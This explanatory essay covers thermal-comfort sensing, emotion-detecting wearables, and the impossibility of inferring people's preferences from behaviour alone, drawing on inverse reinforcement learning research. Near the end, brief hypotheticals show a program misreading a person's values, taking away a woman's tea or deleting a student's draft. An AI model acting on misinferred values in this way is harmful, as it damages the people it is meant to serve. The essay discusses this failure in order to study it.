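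An average is much more useful for designing an office for 500 people than for a room of two. If one person would vote −2 and the other +2, the mean is 0, the score for a neutral room, even though both are uncomfortable. Huang, Yang and Newman point out in *The Potential and Challenges of Inferring Thermal Comfort at Home* that PMV works for large groups in centrally heated and cooled buildings but has predicted individuals' comfort poorly. People also tolerate a wider range of temperatures than it predicts when they can open a window or put on a jumper, as they usually can at home.

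Room temperature alone is even weaker evidence of comfort. In the English homes that CEE describes, the homes of people who said they were uncomfortable in winter did not have lower average or maximum temperatures than those of people who were comfortable. Temperature may matter more than this suggests, because people answered in retrospect and an average can hide a cold hour at breakfast. But a program given only the room's average temperature could not have picked out the uncomfortable households.

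Smart thermostats also don't seem to collect enough data to identify discomfort. In *Capacity of Smart Thermostat Data to Identify Thermal Discomfort*, Bassett tried to use this data to distinguish between people who wanted to be warmer, cooler or the same. The best single measure combined temperature with humidity and compared each home with its own average instead of everyone else's. Even so, she describes the performance as "fairly low", though she thinks better combinations of measurements might help.

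Disappointments like these have led researchers to build personal models, which learn from one person's comfort votes and bodily signals. *Are we adequately accounting for human factors in analyses of thermal comfort* (2025) argues more broadly for paying more attention to individual differences and less to "one size fits all" answers. Skin temperature is an obvious starting point, because the body narrows the blood vessels near the skin to save heat. Cheng and colleagues cite one study in which comfort correlated at 0.78 with finger temperature, and others that classified people as too cool, comfortable or too warm with 73% to 83% accuracy.

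Cheng and colleagues wanted to avoid putting sensors on the skin. They had 16 young women hold their hands in water at 45°C for ten minutes, then filmed one hand with a phone for 50 minutes while a sensor measured the temperature of the other. Software exaggerated tiny changes in the skin's appearance, and a neural network learned to estimate skin temperature from them, with an average error of 0.48°C. That is impressive for a phone camera, but the network estimated temperature rather than comfort, and a hand just out of hot water is warm whether or not the person is comfortable. The women were also similar in age and background, so they represent a narrow range of human skin.

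Of these signals, posture is the closest to a shiver. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Macro pose based non-invasive thermal comfort perception for energy efficiency*, chose 12 poses and gave each a score on Fanger's scale. Wiping away sweat scores +3 and stamping the feet −3. Shaking shoulders score only −1, or "slightly cool", while folded arms score −2. If shivering is the body's last resort, we would expect shaking shoulders to score as colder than folded arms. Folded arms also may not mean that someone is cold, since plenty of people fold their arms in warm rooms.

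To check the poses, Yang and colleagues asked 369 people whether each one was a response to cold, heat or neither. The answers matched the researchers' expectations for ten of the 12 poses. For crossed legs, 47% said cold and 44% said neither. The researchers kept that pose anyway and suggested that some people had misunderstood the description.

They then tested the software on three people and report that it could recognise all 12 poses. They give no accuracy rate, and say it sometimes confused walking with stamping during development. Walking scores 0 and stamping −3, so that mistake would classify someone crossing the room as freezing. The questionnaire also measures only what people think a pose means when they see it described. To learn how people in that pose feel, the researchers would have had to find people already in it and ask them.

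### Seven households

In the autumn of 2014, Huang and colleagues put sensors in seven Michigan homes for four weeks. Eleven people wore a wristband that measured skin temperature, sweat, activity and the temperature of the air close to the body. While they were at home, their phones could prompt them about every half hour to report how warm or cold they felt, how comfortable they were, what they were wearing and what they were doing. The researchers combined the first two answers into five levels, from uncomfortably cold to uncomfortably warm. In interviews, participants explained that "uncomfortable" meant they would certainly do something about it, whereas "slightly uncomfortable" meant that it could wait.

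The study collected 1,132 complete reports. The best model's predictions were off by 0.73 of a level on average, compared with 1.2 levels for always predicting "comfortable" and 1.1 for using PMV. With each error squared to give large mistakes more weight, the model's error was about half that of the other two.

This result is easy to overinterpret. Always predicting "comfortable" would give the error of 1.2 if all five levels were equally common, but people were comfortable in 76% of the reports. In daily life, a program that always made that prediction would therefore have been exactly right about three times in four. Huang and colleagues gave the rare levels more weight in training because the model could otherwise have learned to predict comfort every time and never detected discomfort.

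A second test shows the drawback of that choice. The researchers trained the model on half of the reports and used it to predict the other half, then swapped the halves. The counts allow a calculation like the one for shivering. People were slightly or badly uncomfortable from cold in 94 reports, and the model predicted cold discomfort in 71 of them. But it predicted cold discomfort 293 times altogether, so it was right about 24% of the time when it made that prediction. In 208 of the 293 cases, the person was comfortable. These figures are rough, since the paper's two tables disagree about how many reports fell into each level. They still provide a real example of a fairly sensitive detector producing mostly false alarms, because most people at home are comfortable most of the time.

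Huang and colleagues then used people's diaries and interviews to examine 79 of the model's worst errors, and found six situations that caused errors.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| A nearby source of heat or cold | A laptop on a man's lap kept him comfortable in a room at 19.8°C |
| A rapid change | A woman had just left a warm bed for a room at 18.9°C and felt fine, but the model predicted that she was uncomfortably cold |
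| Extra cover or moving air | A puppy sat on someone's lap; a fan kept a woman comfortable at 27.8°C |
| Light exercise or housework | People moving things around on a cool day were warmer than the model predicted |
| Trouble with the data | A woman was uncomfortably warm but voted "slightly cool" because she had just drunk cold water |
| Differences between people | A man's hands were getting cold at 16.5°C, but he was used to that and felt comfortable |

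Better equipment could fix much of this. A wristband that took readings more often might detect the move from bed to bedroom, and comparing the air near the body with the air in the room might reveal the blanket, or possibly the puppy. More precise sensors would not have helped with the man with cold hands, because the sensors had correctly detected the cold and the model's mistake was about whether he minded it.

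The results may also overstate the model's accuracy. The weather was mild, and only nine people supplied enough reports to be of much use. In the main test, the model had been trained on other reports by the same people, so it would probably do worse in a new home. It relied on people saying what they were wearing. Its errors grew slightly without that information, and a good deal with the wristband alone.

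### From predicting comfort to changing the temperature

A thermostat has to turn a prediction into an action. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) tried to link the two, using existing data from 14 people. The data included each person's heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and the air temperature near the body, along with their votes on whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or the same. The researchers trained a separate model for each person on that person's earlier votes and tested it on the last fifth. This is a fairer test than mixing early and late votes, since a real thermostat also has to predict the future from the past.

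Average accuracy was around 70%, but it ranged from about 39% for one person to 93% for another. High accuracy does not necessarily mean a model is good, since one that was right 89% of the time would have done just as well by always predicting that person's most common vote.

A statistic known as Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

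A kappa of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance, given how often each vote occurs. The model with 89% accuracy had a kappa of 0. Another person's model was right only 62% of the time but had a kappa of 0.25, so it had learned more about what that person wanted. In the version with the best average accuracy, which also used eight hours of weather data, kappa was 0.11 or lower for nine of the 14 people and no higher than 0.30 for the other five.

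These models then guided three programs that learned, by trial and error, when to raise or lower the temperature. At each step, a program could change the temperature by up to five degrees in either direction. Its reward was the model's probability that the person would want no further change, minus penalties for large changes, switching back and forth, and using energy.

The most cautious program left the temperature alone about 98% of the time. It matched people's recorded votes in 69% of cases, largely because people mostly wanted no change. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly below 0. A more active program matched the votes only 44% of the time at best, but it was better at detecting when someone wanted a change. The third program scored highest on comfort, at about 0.7.

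That comfort score came from a simulation, not from people's votes, because the data included neither indoor temperatures nor any record of the heating. After each simulated change, the program used the person's model again to predict whether they would now be content. The same model was used to recommend the change and to score the result, so if it was wrong about someone, a bad recommendation could still get a high score.

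Even a model that predicts people's votes well may be a poor guide to changing the temperature. It may learn that a man with warm wrists tends to want a cooler room. But if his wrists are warm because he has just run upstairs, he will want less cooling in ten minutes whatever the thermostat does. We can't tell from his past votes how he would have felt in a cooler room, because he wasn't in one when he voted. Ihianle and colleagues acknowledge that their temperature changes were stand-ins for real ones. Finding out whether the model's advice makes people more comfortable will require following it in a real room and asking the people there.

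## Can sensors tell how someone feels?

Many smartwatches score their wearers' stress, and some software labels faces as angry or sad. These systems infer feelings from the body, as a thermostat might infer discomfort from a shiver, but they have to distinguish many more feelings.

### From a heartbeat to a label

Most emotion-sensing systems follow the same steps:

1. A sensor records a signal, such as heart rate, a voice, a video of a face, or skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.
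2. Software reduces the recording to features, such as the pitch of the voice, how far the eyebrows have dropped, or how much the time between heartbeats varies.
3. A model turns the features into an output like "stress" or "anger". It has learned to do this from examples that already had labels.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft software that analysed video of a face and gave a confidence level for each of several emotions, including contempt and surprise.

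The model learns to reproduce its labels, so if they are wrong about how people felt, it will repeat the mistakes. Testing it on more labels from the same source won't expose those mistakes.

Some of the facial expressions used to train emotion-recognition models are acted. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* explains that earlier studies often asked ordinary people or amateur actors to pose after a very short prompt, such as "your cousin has just died". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that such prompts lead people to fall back on stereotypes, like frowning for sadness. A model trained on these poses learns what people think sadness looks like, and may do badly on someone who feels sad while washing the dishes.

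Better actors and better prompts don't produce consistent expressions for each emotion either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. The study didn't measure what the actors felt, because they were performing and the emotion assigned to each scenario was based on other people's ratings of it.

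Laboratory tasks can produce real feelings, but researchers usually choose those feelings in advance. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, they start with categories such as anger and fear, choose film clips or music likely to evoke typical cases, and tend to pick the ones that separate the categories best. This leaves out the mild and mixed feelings that people have for most of an ordinary day.

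One public dataset, described in *Psychophysiology of positive and negative emotions*, combines seven such experiments. In one, 142 undergraduates looked at pictures and prepared a speech, and the researchers aimed to evoke several emotions, including threat. If a designer labelled everyone preparing a speech as threatened, that would include any student who loves public speaking. People in laboratories also tend to sit still, so a model trained on their data may never learn how climbing stairs affects the heart.

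A cheaper option is to ask strangers to label the emotions in faces, but they can get these badly wrong. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of Serena Williams after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her expression is easy to misread in the close-up, but the wider photograph makes it obvious that she is triumphant. The labels may also depend on who the strangers are. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces.

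The remaining labels are self-reports. They have faults too, but they are the only labels here that come from someone with direct access to the feeling.

### Scowls and fingerprints

A good sign of anger would have to be reliable, meaning that angry people usually show it, and specific, meaning that people who aren't angry usually don't. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether facial movements have these properties. Their review covered more than 1,000 findings, according to its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science.

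They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than expected by chance. But how people express anger varies substantially between cultures, situations, and even people in the same situation. Some angry people smile or laugh. A scowl also often has nothing to do with emotion, since people scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Software that treats scowling as anger will therefore miss many angry people and label some people angry when they are not.

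Signals from inside the body might be more informative, since people can't easily fake a heart rate. An old idea in psychology is that each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes, such as in heart rate, breathing and sweating, like a fingerprint. On this view, the pattern can vary from one occasion to the next and still identify the emotion. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested this idea by combining 202 laboratory studies that had evoked emotions in healthy adults and measured their bodily responses.

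Emotions clearly affected the body. Across the emotions, 59.4% of the bodily measures increased on average. But the overall patterns did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses to the same emotion often varied a lot between studies. Siegel and colleagues think this variation is part of what emotions are. Shouting in anger and freezing in anger place different demands on the heart and lungs, so we should expect different patterns.

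Defenders of fingerprints reply that a film clip in a laboratory may be too weak to produce the real pattern. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of evoking emotion, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of the variation. This is some evidence against the reply, but it isn't conclusive, because no ethical laboratory method can make people nearly as angry as someone whose partner has been unfaithful.

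By contrast, *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found bodily states that occurred more during some emotional film clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the difference. The participants were also all healthy older adults.

For someone designing a watch, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because even if anger produces a distinct pattern of bodily signals, the watch would have to detect it with a few sensors on a moving wrist.

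### From feeling to signal and back

A racing heart has many causes, so it can be poor evidence of fear even in a man whose heart races every time he is afraid. Suppose his heart races 200 times in a month: 10 times from fear, 30 from excitement, and 160 from stairs, coffee and running for buses. Only 5% of the episodes are caused by fear. A more accurate heart sensor would not improve this figure, because his heart really is racing in the other 190.

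A motion sensor would help. If it identified all the episodes caused by exertion and, for the sake of argument, those caused by coffee, 40 would remain, and 10 of those (25%) would be fear. The remaining episodes are harder to separate because fear and excitement both prepare the body for action. Researchers call this activation "arousal" and distinguish it from "valence", which is whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil size mostly follow arousal. Adding one of them to a heart sensor would therefore do little to separate the man's fear from his excitement.

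The same review lists heart rate among the measures that track valence, so a watch might be able to tell pleasant arousal from unpleasant. The best way to test this is to ask people how they feel while they are wearing watches.

### Asking 730 students

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025). Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days. Four times a day, they used their phones to rate statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, based on heart rate, the variation between heartbeats, and activity. The researchers compared each rating with the average score over the surrounding half hour.

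They analysed stress for 730 students and made similar comparisons for tiredness and sleep. The last column below shows the strength of each link, where 0 means no link and values near 1 or −1 mean a very close one.

| What the student rated | What the watch measured | Change in the watch measure when the rating rose by one step | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress now | Stress score, 0 to 100 | Up 0.5 points | 0.026 |
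| Tiredness now | "Body battery", 0 to 100 | Down 1.6 points | −0.082 |
| Quality of last night's sleep | Hours asleep | Up about 20 minutes | 0.26 |

The watch's stress scores were almost unrelated to the students' own ratings. If a student went from not at all stressed to very stressed, the watch's score would rise on average by about three points out of 100. Time of day made a much larger difference, with scores about 23 points higher in the evening than at the first prompt of the day. When the analysis left out time of day, the students' ratings accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in the watch's scores.

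The way the researchers matched scores to ratings does not seem to explain the weak link. They tried 15 time windows, which lasted from 15 minutes to four hours and fell before, around or after the prompt, and the link was weak in all of them.

One of several possible explanations is that measuring arousal doesn't distinguish pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, a difference known as valence. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, points out that a faster heartbeat could mean that someone is afraid, excited or sexually aroused.

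Another explanation is that "stress" means different things to a physiologist and to a student. The body can be under strain without the person feeling stressed. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the same model of watch recorded raised stress scores after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. If so, the score may be a decent measure of something other than how the wearer feels. Some wearables agree fairly well with laboratory equipment on bodily arousal.

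Garmin's stress score may also be a poor measure of stress. Garmin keeps its formula secret. About 57% of the scores fell between 0 and 25, the range Garmin describes as rest, and there appears to be an artificial cut-off at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company may not want to tell its customers too often that they are stressed.

The students' stress ratings are limited too. They came from a single question, which is a crude measure. The average was only 2.4 out of 7, which leaves little variation for a watch to detect, and the study had excluded people with moderate or severe depression and some other mental health problems. A group with more stress might show a stronger link. But the same method did find a link for sleep, with the same students, watches and phones.

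### What a 12.5% error means

A study from Geneva seems to suggest otherwise. Researchers gave 88 volunteers a smartwatch and a phone app for ten months, and AI predicted their emotional and cognitive states with an average error of "just 12.5%", according to *Your Smartwatch Could One Day Track Your Brain Health*, a press release republished by Technology Networks. Emotional states were the easiest to predict, with errors generally between 5% and 10%.

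It would be natural to read this as being right seven times out of eight. The paper behind it, by Matias, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Digital biomarkers for brain health*, uses a different measure. Every three months, participants filled in questionnaires on things like stress, anxiety and hostility, and took tests of memory and attention. This gave 21 outcomes for each of the 82 people in the final analysis. For each outcome, the researchers took the average distance between the predicted and actual results and divided it by the range of possible or typical results:

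scaled error = average distance between prediction and result / range of results

On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, a 12.5% error means being wrong by five points on average. Whether that is good depends on how much people's scores differ. Suppose half of a group scores 10 and the other half 20. A program that uses no sensor data and predicts 15 for everyone is always wrong by five points, so its error is also 12.5%, even though it can't tell who is more stressed.

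Matias and colleagues compared their AI models with a baseline that, for each outcome, predicted the average of all participants over the whole study. The models did significantly better than the baseline on three of the 21 outcomes: attention, cognitive flexibility and one of two tests of verbal fluency. With 21 comparisons at the usual significance threshold, we'd expect about one significant result by chance. The baseline did significantly better on hostility. The other 17 outcomes, including stress, anxiety and depression, showed no significant difference.

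So the study gives no clear evidence that the sensors helped to predict any emotional state. The researchers point out that 82 people may be too few to detect a small improvement, and larger studies might find one. The low error for emotions, which made the headlines, is probably due more to how little people's answers varied than to the sensors. The stress model had an error of only 8.1%, but it wasn't significantly better than guessing the average.

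On this reading, the Geneva result fits quite well with the Dutch one. The two studies also measured different things. The students rated how they felt at that moment, whereas the Geneva volunteers, who were all at least 45, answered questionnaires four times in ten months. Even a very good model of those questionnaires would not show how someone felt at a given moment.

The models also relied on information from outside the body. When they predicted emotional states for people who were not in their training data, weather was among the most useful kinds of data, along with heart rate and air pollution. Bad weather may well affect moods, but a model that uses it will make similar predictions for everyone experiencing the same weather.

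### Comparing people with themselves

A common response to these problems is to give each person their own baseline. A heart rate of 80 may be normal for one person and a sign of agitation in another whose heart usually beats 55 times a minute. Comparing each person only with their own past readings removes this difference, and it takes no extra work once they have worn the watch for a few weeks.

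For its main result, the student study already compared each student's ratings with that student's own average, and the link with stress was still tiny. A baseline would also need to account for the time of day, or it would flag nearly everyone in the evening.

The watch's score rose when some students felt more stressed and fell when others did. If the links between score and feeling follow the bell-shaped distribution that the researchers' model assumes, the score fell as stress rose for about a third of the students. Adjusting for each person's average score can't correct for this. The system would have to learn what a high score means for each person, which it can do only by asking them how they feel often enough to tell a real pattern from noise.

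The Geneva study allows a rough test of whether training a model on someone's data helps it predict that person's emotions. The researchers first tested their models on people left out of the training data, and then on a left-out round of questionnaires from people whose other rounds were included. Training on a person's other rounds reduced the average error for three of the six emotional outcomes and increased it for the other three, including stress, where it rose from 8.1% to 8.7%. But four rounds of questionnaires provide very little data about each person, so this is weak evidence against personal models. The team is now collecting 24 months of data and, according to AlphaGalileo's *Predicting brain health with a smartwatch*, will examine how the people whose models work best differ from those whose models work worst.

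Combining sensors is more promising in principle, because a second sensor can rule out causes that the first can't, as the motion sensor did for the man running for buses. But recent results are discouraging even for combined sensors. Garmin's score already uses movement as well as heart rate, and the Geneva models used 38 kinds of data. Neither could detect what often matters most, such as whether the student had an exam that morning or a date that evening.

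UbiMyTherapist, a system from the University of Ottawa, combines heart rate variability with tone of voice and written text. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes how the system tries to detect distress and offer support before the user asks for it. This is a good aim, since people in distress often find it hard to reach out. Adding text is probably the most promising part, but if someone has written "I can't cope with this week", their heart rate may not add much.

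The researchers tested the system with 24 people, which is enough to learn whether people find it usable but far too few to estimate how often it would miss someone in serious trouble or interrupt someone who is fine. Matias and colleagues suggest that models like theirs could help doctors spot early signs of mental illness, and acknowledge the risks of false alarms and false reassurance. They can't measure either risk for mental illness from their study, because it excluded anyone who reported a mental health diagnosis.

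Even if a watch correctly detects that a student is stressed the night before an exam, she may not want her phone to silence her messages and suggest a breathing exercise. A friend may be texting her the notes she missed.

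## Can enough observation settle what a person wants?

A watch has only a few sensors, so its mistakes about a student's mood might come from a shortage of data. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a program with all the data anyone could collect about a person's behaviour could not work out what that person wants from behaviour alone. Such a program could predict what the woman in the office will do in any situation, including ones she has never been in. It would know that she will shiver at 16°C, that she will put on a jumper if a colleague offers her one, and that she won't ask for one.

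### Values and the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the joint result of a reward function and a "planner", which is their name for whatever turns a person's values into action. A planner includes good reasoning, but also false beliefs, bad habits and reflexes. The noisy-rational formula describes one simple planner. If R is the woman's reward function, p is her planner, and π is what she would do in every situation, then:

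p(R) = π

The program knows π and has to find both p and R. This is a bit like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are. Here are three pairs that predict the same shiver, with invented values:

| Explanation | Value of shivering to her | Value of keeping still to her | Her planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | +1 | −1 | She always does what she values most |
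| Perfect minimiser | −1 | +1 | She always does what she values least |
| Reflex | −1 | +1 | Her muscles respond to cold whatever she values |

A program designed on the assumption that she is a maximiser would keep the room cold for her. A program based on either of the other two explanations would warm it, so the minimiser explanation is harmless here. But she also drinks tea and chats to her colleague. If she always does what she values least, she must hate both, and a program designed to help her would take away the tea.

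The reflex explanation is correct, but a reflex can't show what she values. The −1 in the table therefore comes from what we already know about how people usually feel when they are cold, not from the shiver.

### What more data can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. In effect, this treats everything the woman does as a reflex, which is compatible with her wanting anything at all. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems because they show that no method can succeed without some assumptions about the problem.

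Much ordinary ambiguity is easier to deal with. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions often fit the same behaviour, because there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. Some differences between these functions, such as a doubling of every value, leave the person's ranking of the options unchanged. The program can resolve others by observing the person in a new situation. For example, if a man who leaves his heating off no longer has to pay for it, the program can see whether he turns it on. A thermometer can also help to show whether a shivering woman has a fever. The new evidence helps in these cases because the competing explanations predict different observations.

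The maximiser and minimiser explanations always predict the same behaviour. Suppose the colleague offers the woman a jumper and she puts it on. This counts against the idea that she likes shivering in general. But the maximiser explanation only requires her to value whatever she does in each situation, so she can like shivering when there is no jumper and like wearing one when there is. In symbols, R(s, a) = 1 if a is what she does in situation s, and 0 otherwise. Each new observation only adds to the list of things she supposedly likes.

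A program that can't tell what she wants might act cautiously, but this only helps up to a point. The "regret" of a decision is how much worse it is than the best available one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the program does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Suppose the woman's ideal temperature is either 16°C or 26°C, and each degree away from it is equally bad. The worst possible mistake is ten degrees. Setting the heating to 21°C guarantees a five-degree mistake, and any other setting risks a bigger one.

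### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simpler ones. That preference seems to rule out the maximiser explanation, because its list of likes is endless.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations would not rule out the maximiser explanation. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program that predicts everything the woman does is a million characters long. A planner and a reward function that together predict everything she does can't be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function produces the same predictions. The maximiser explanation needs only that program plus perhaps a hundred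 characters of code to give a score of 1 to whatever the program predicts and then pick the highest score, so it is almost as short as an explanation can be.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, psychologists have found that thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and planner would have to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people disagree about what is rational, and that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. These are good reasons to expect the true explanation to be complicated, but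 they don't prove it, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this part a conjecture.

Another part of the argument doesn't depend on that conjecture. Suppose we reverse the sign of every value in the true explanation, then change the planner so that it reverses the signs back before it does anything else. The new planner and values predict exactly the same behaviour and take only a few more characters to write, but everything the woman wants has become something she wants to avoid. So even if her true values were very simple, a preference for simplicity would hardly distinguish them from their opposite.

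One technical objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all the others are very long, but this would work only because the inventor had built the answer into the language. Rohin Shah raises a more practical doubt in his introduction to Armstrong's plain-language account of the argument. He finds the proof suggestive, but notes that it does not clearly extend to all the kinds of simplicity used in machine learning.

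### How people manage it

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. For example, anyone who sees a man touch a hot pan and snatch his hand away can tell that he doesn't want to be burned. This seems to be a strong objection to the theorem.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must rely on assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People tend to agree about what others want because they share many of these assumptions.

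Some evidence suggests that people do bring assumptions of this kind. In the experiments in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, participants judged what others liked from those people's choices. A model that works backwards from choices to preferences matched their judgements, and the participants did not expect the choosers to be perfectly rational. The experiments don't show where this assumption came from. Shared assumptions could also still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

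The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theorem less alarming in practice, because designers have human assumptions too and can build them into a program. People disagree about how many assumptions they would need. In the discussion below Armstrong's account, one reader described picking up a knife that morning and using it to make a sandwich. The reader argued that this was enough to reject any theory on which the reader had wanted to be stabbed, and that a modest collection of similar examples would remove most of the dangerous theories. Armstrong answered that particular theories are easy to reject, but that a huge number remain, many of them simpler than the true one.

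Both may be right. A few obvious assumptions will rule out theories nobody believes, such as the perfect minimiser. They won't settle subtler cases, such as the smoker who wishes to quit, and most of a real program's mistakes are likely to be of this kind.

### Ruling out the maximiser and the minimiser

The perfect minimiser is easier to reject, because we only have to assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Behaviour, including speech, cannot justify this assumption. If the woman says "I'd like it warmer", a perfect minimiser who hates warmth would have said the same thing to get it.

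Evolution provides a partial justification, since an animal that always worked against its own need for food and warmth would soon die. But evolution favours behaviour that helps animals survive and reproduce, which may not be what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn against equating human goals with evolution's. Our own experience may be a better justification. When I reach for a blanket, I generally know that I want it, and other people are built much like me.

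This assumption doesn't rule out the perfect maximiser, who always gets what she wants. To rule her out, we need an assumption about either her values or her planner. We could assume that her values resemble other people's, and hardly anyone likes to sit shivering at a desk. The winter swimmer shows that we should treat this resemblance as only probable.

Alternatively, we could assume that actions reveal values only when they come from a process that takes values into account. This rules out treating the shiver as a choice, but it requires information about how her body works, not just a record of what she does.

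Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how knowing the way someone reasons can help show what they want. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is even stronger. She decides to stay in. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from her cards, which favour her. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and be judging the odds from his confidence, which suggests that she will lose. She would make the same move in either case, although her goals would be opposite. If Alice were a computer program, we could check the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

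Even then, we would have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. This step is much harder if Alice is human, because brains have no labelled variables. It is fairly easy for shivering, because physiologists know roughly which signals trigger it. It is harder for the smoker, because both his craving and his wish to quit affect his decisions, and a brain scan can't show which of them ought to count.

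### Learning the planner from examples

A designer might have a neural network learn from data how people plan, rather than write down every human error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people who moved around small grids to reach rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds of simulated people also made random errors.

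The researchers knew that the task was impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They tried two ways of ruling out explanations like the perfect minimiser. In one, they first trained the program to model how the person planned, using 7,000 examples labelled with what the person wanted. In the other, they used no such examples, but trained the network to imitate a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

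The researchers scored each method by working out the best plan for the values it had inferred, then measuring how much of the available reward the person would actually get from that plan.

| What the program assumed about the planner | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67% |
| The person is noisy-rational | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
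| Learned, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. Without the starting point, the program was better at predicting what people would do, but its conclusions about what they wanted were almost worthless. When the simulated person planned perfectly, this version predicted 72% of their moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from a nearly perfect planner. Its inferred values were worth only 3% of the best possible reward, compared with 89% for the other version, so a designer who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the one with far worse inferred values.

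How much this matters depends on the program's job. As Skalse and Abate explain, a program that only has to imitate someone can use the wrong reward function, as long as it helps the program imitate them. A heating program that copies a household's schedule may therefore do fine until it has to make a decision the household has never made.

Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by the results for learned planners, although they look good in the table. All the methods in the table used a neural network that could only plan approximately. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-perfect planning, the score for people who planned perfectly rose to 98%, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. The exact planner even did better on people with systematic biases, as long as they made no random errors. For some of the people who did make random errors,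 its score fell to 9%. The researchers concluded that designers would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists already know. The people in these tests were simulated, and real people may not plan the same way from one task to the next.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred values. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but ends up working late into the night and missing the deadline. The student underestimated how long the paper would take. A program that instead attributed this behaviour to a preference for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft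 so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that using the wrong model of people made it much harder to infer what they wanted than their irrationality itself did. The study simulated people with various biases and compared a program that was given each person's bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. In one case, a person who could see only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. The program that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the distant one. When the program was given the person's bias, the bias sometimes helped it infer what the person wanted.

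Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a program can make in its model of how people choose and still be certain to identify the best plan for the person. If the program assumes that people always choose the best option, that assumption must be exactly right. If it uses the noisy-rational model, it can still find the best plan as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other, even if the formula is wrong about how often they choose the rest. But to rank all the possible plans correctly, the program can be wrong only about β, the number that represents how reliably people choose the better option.

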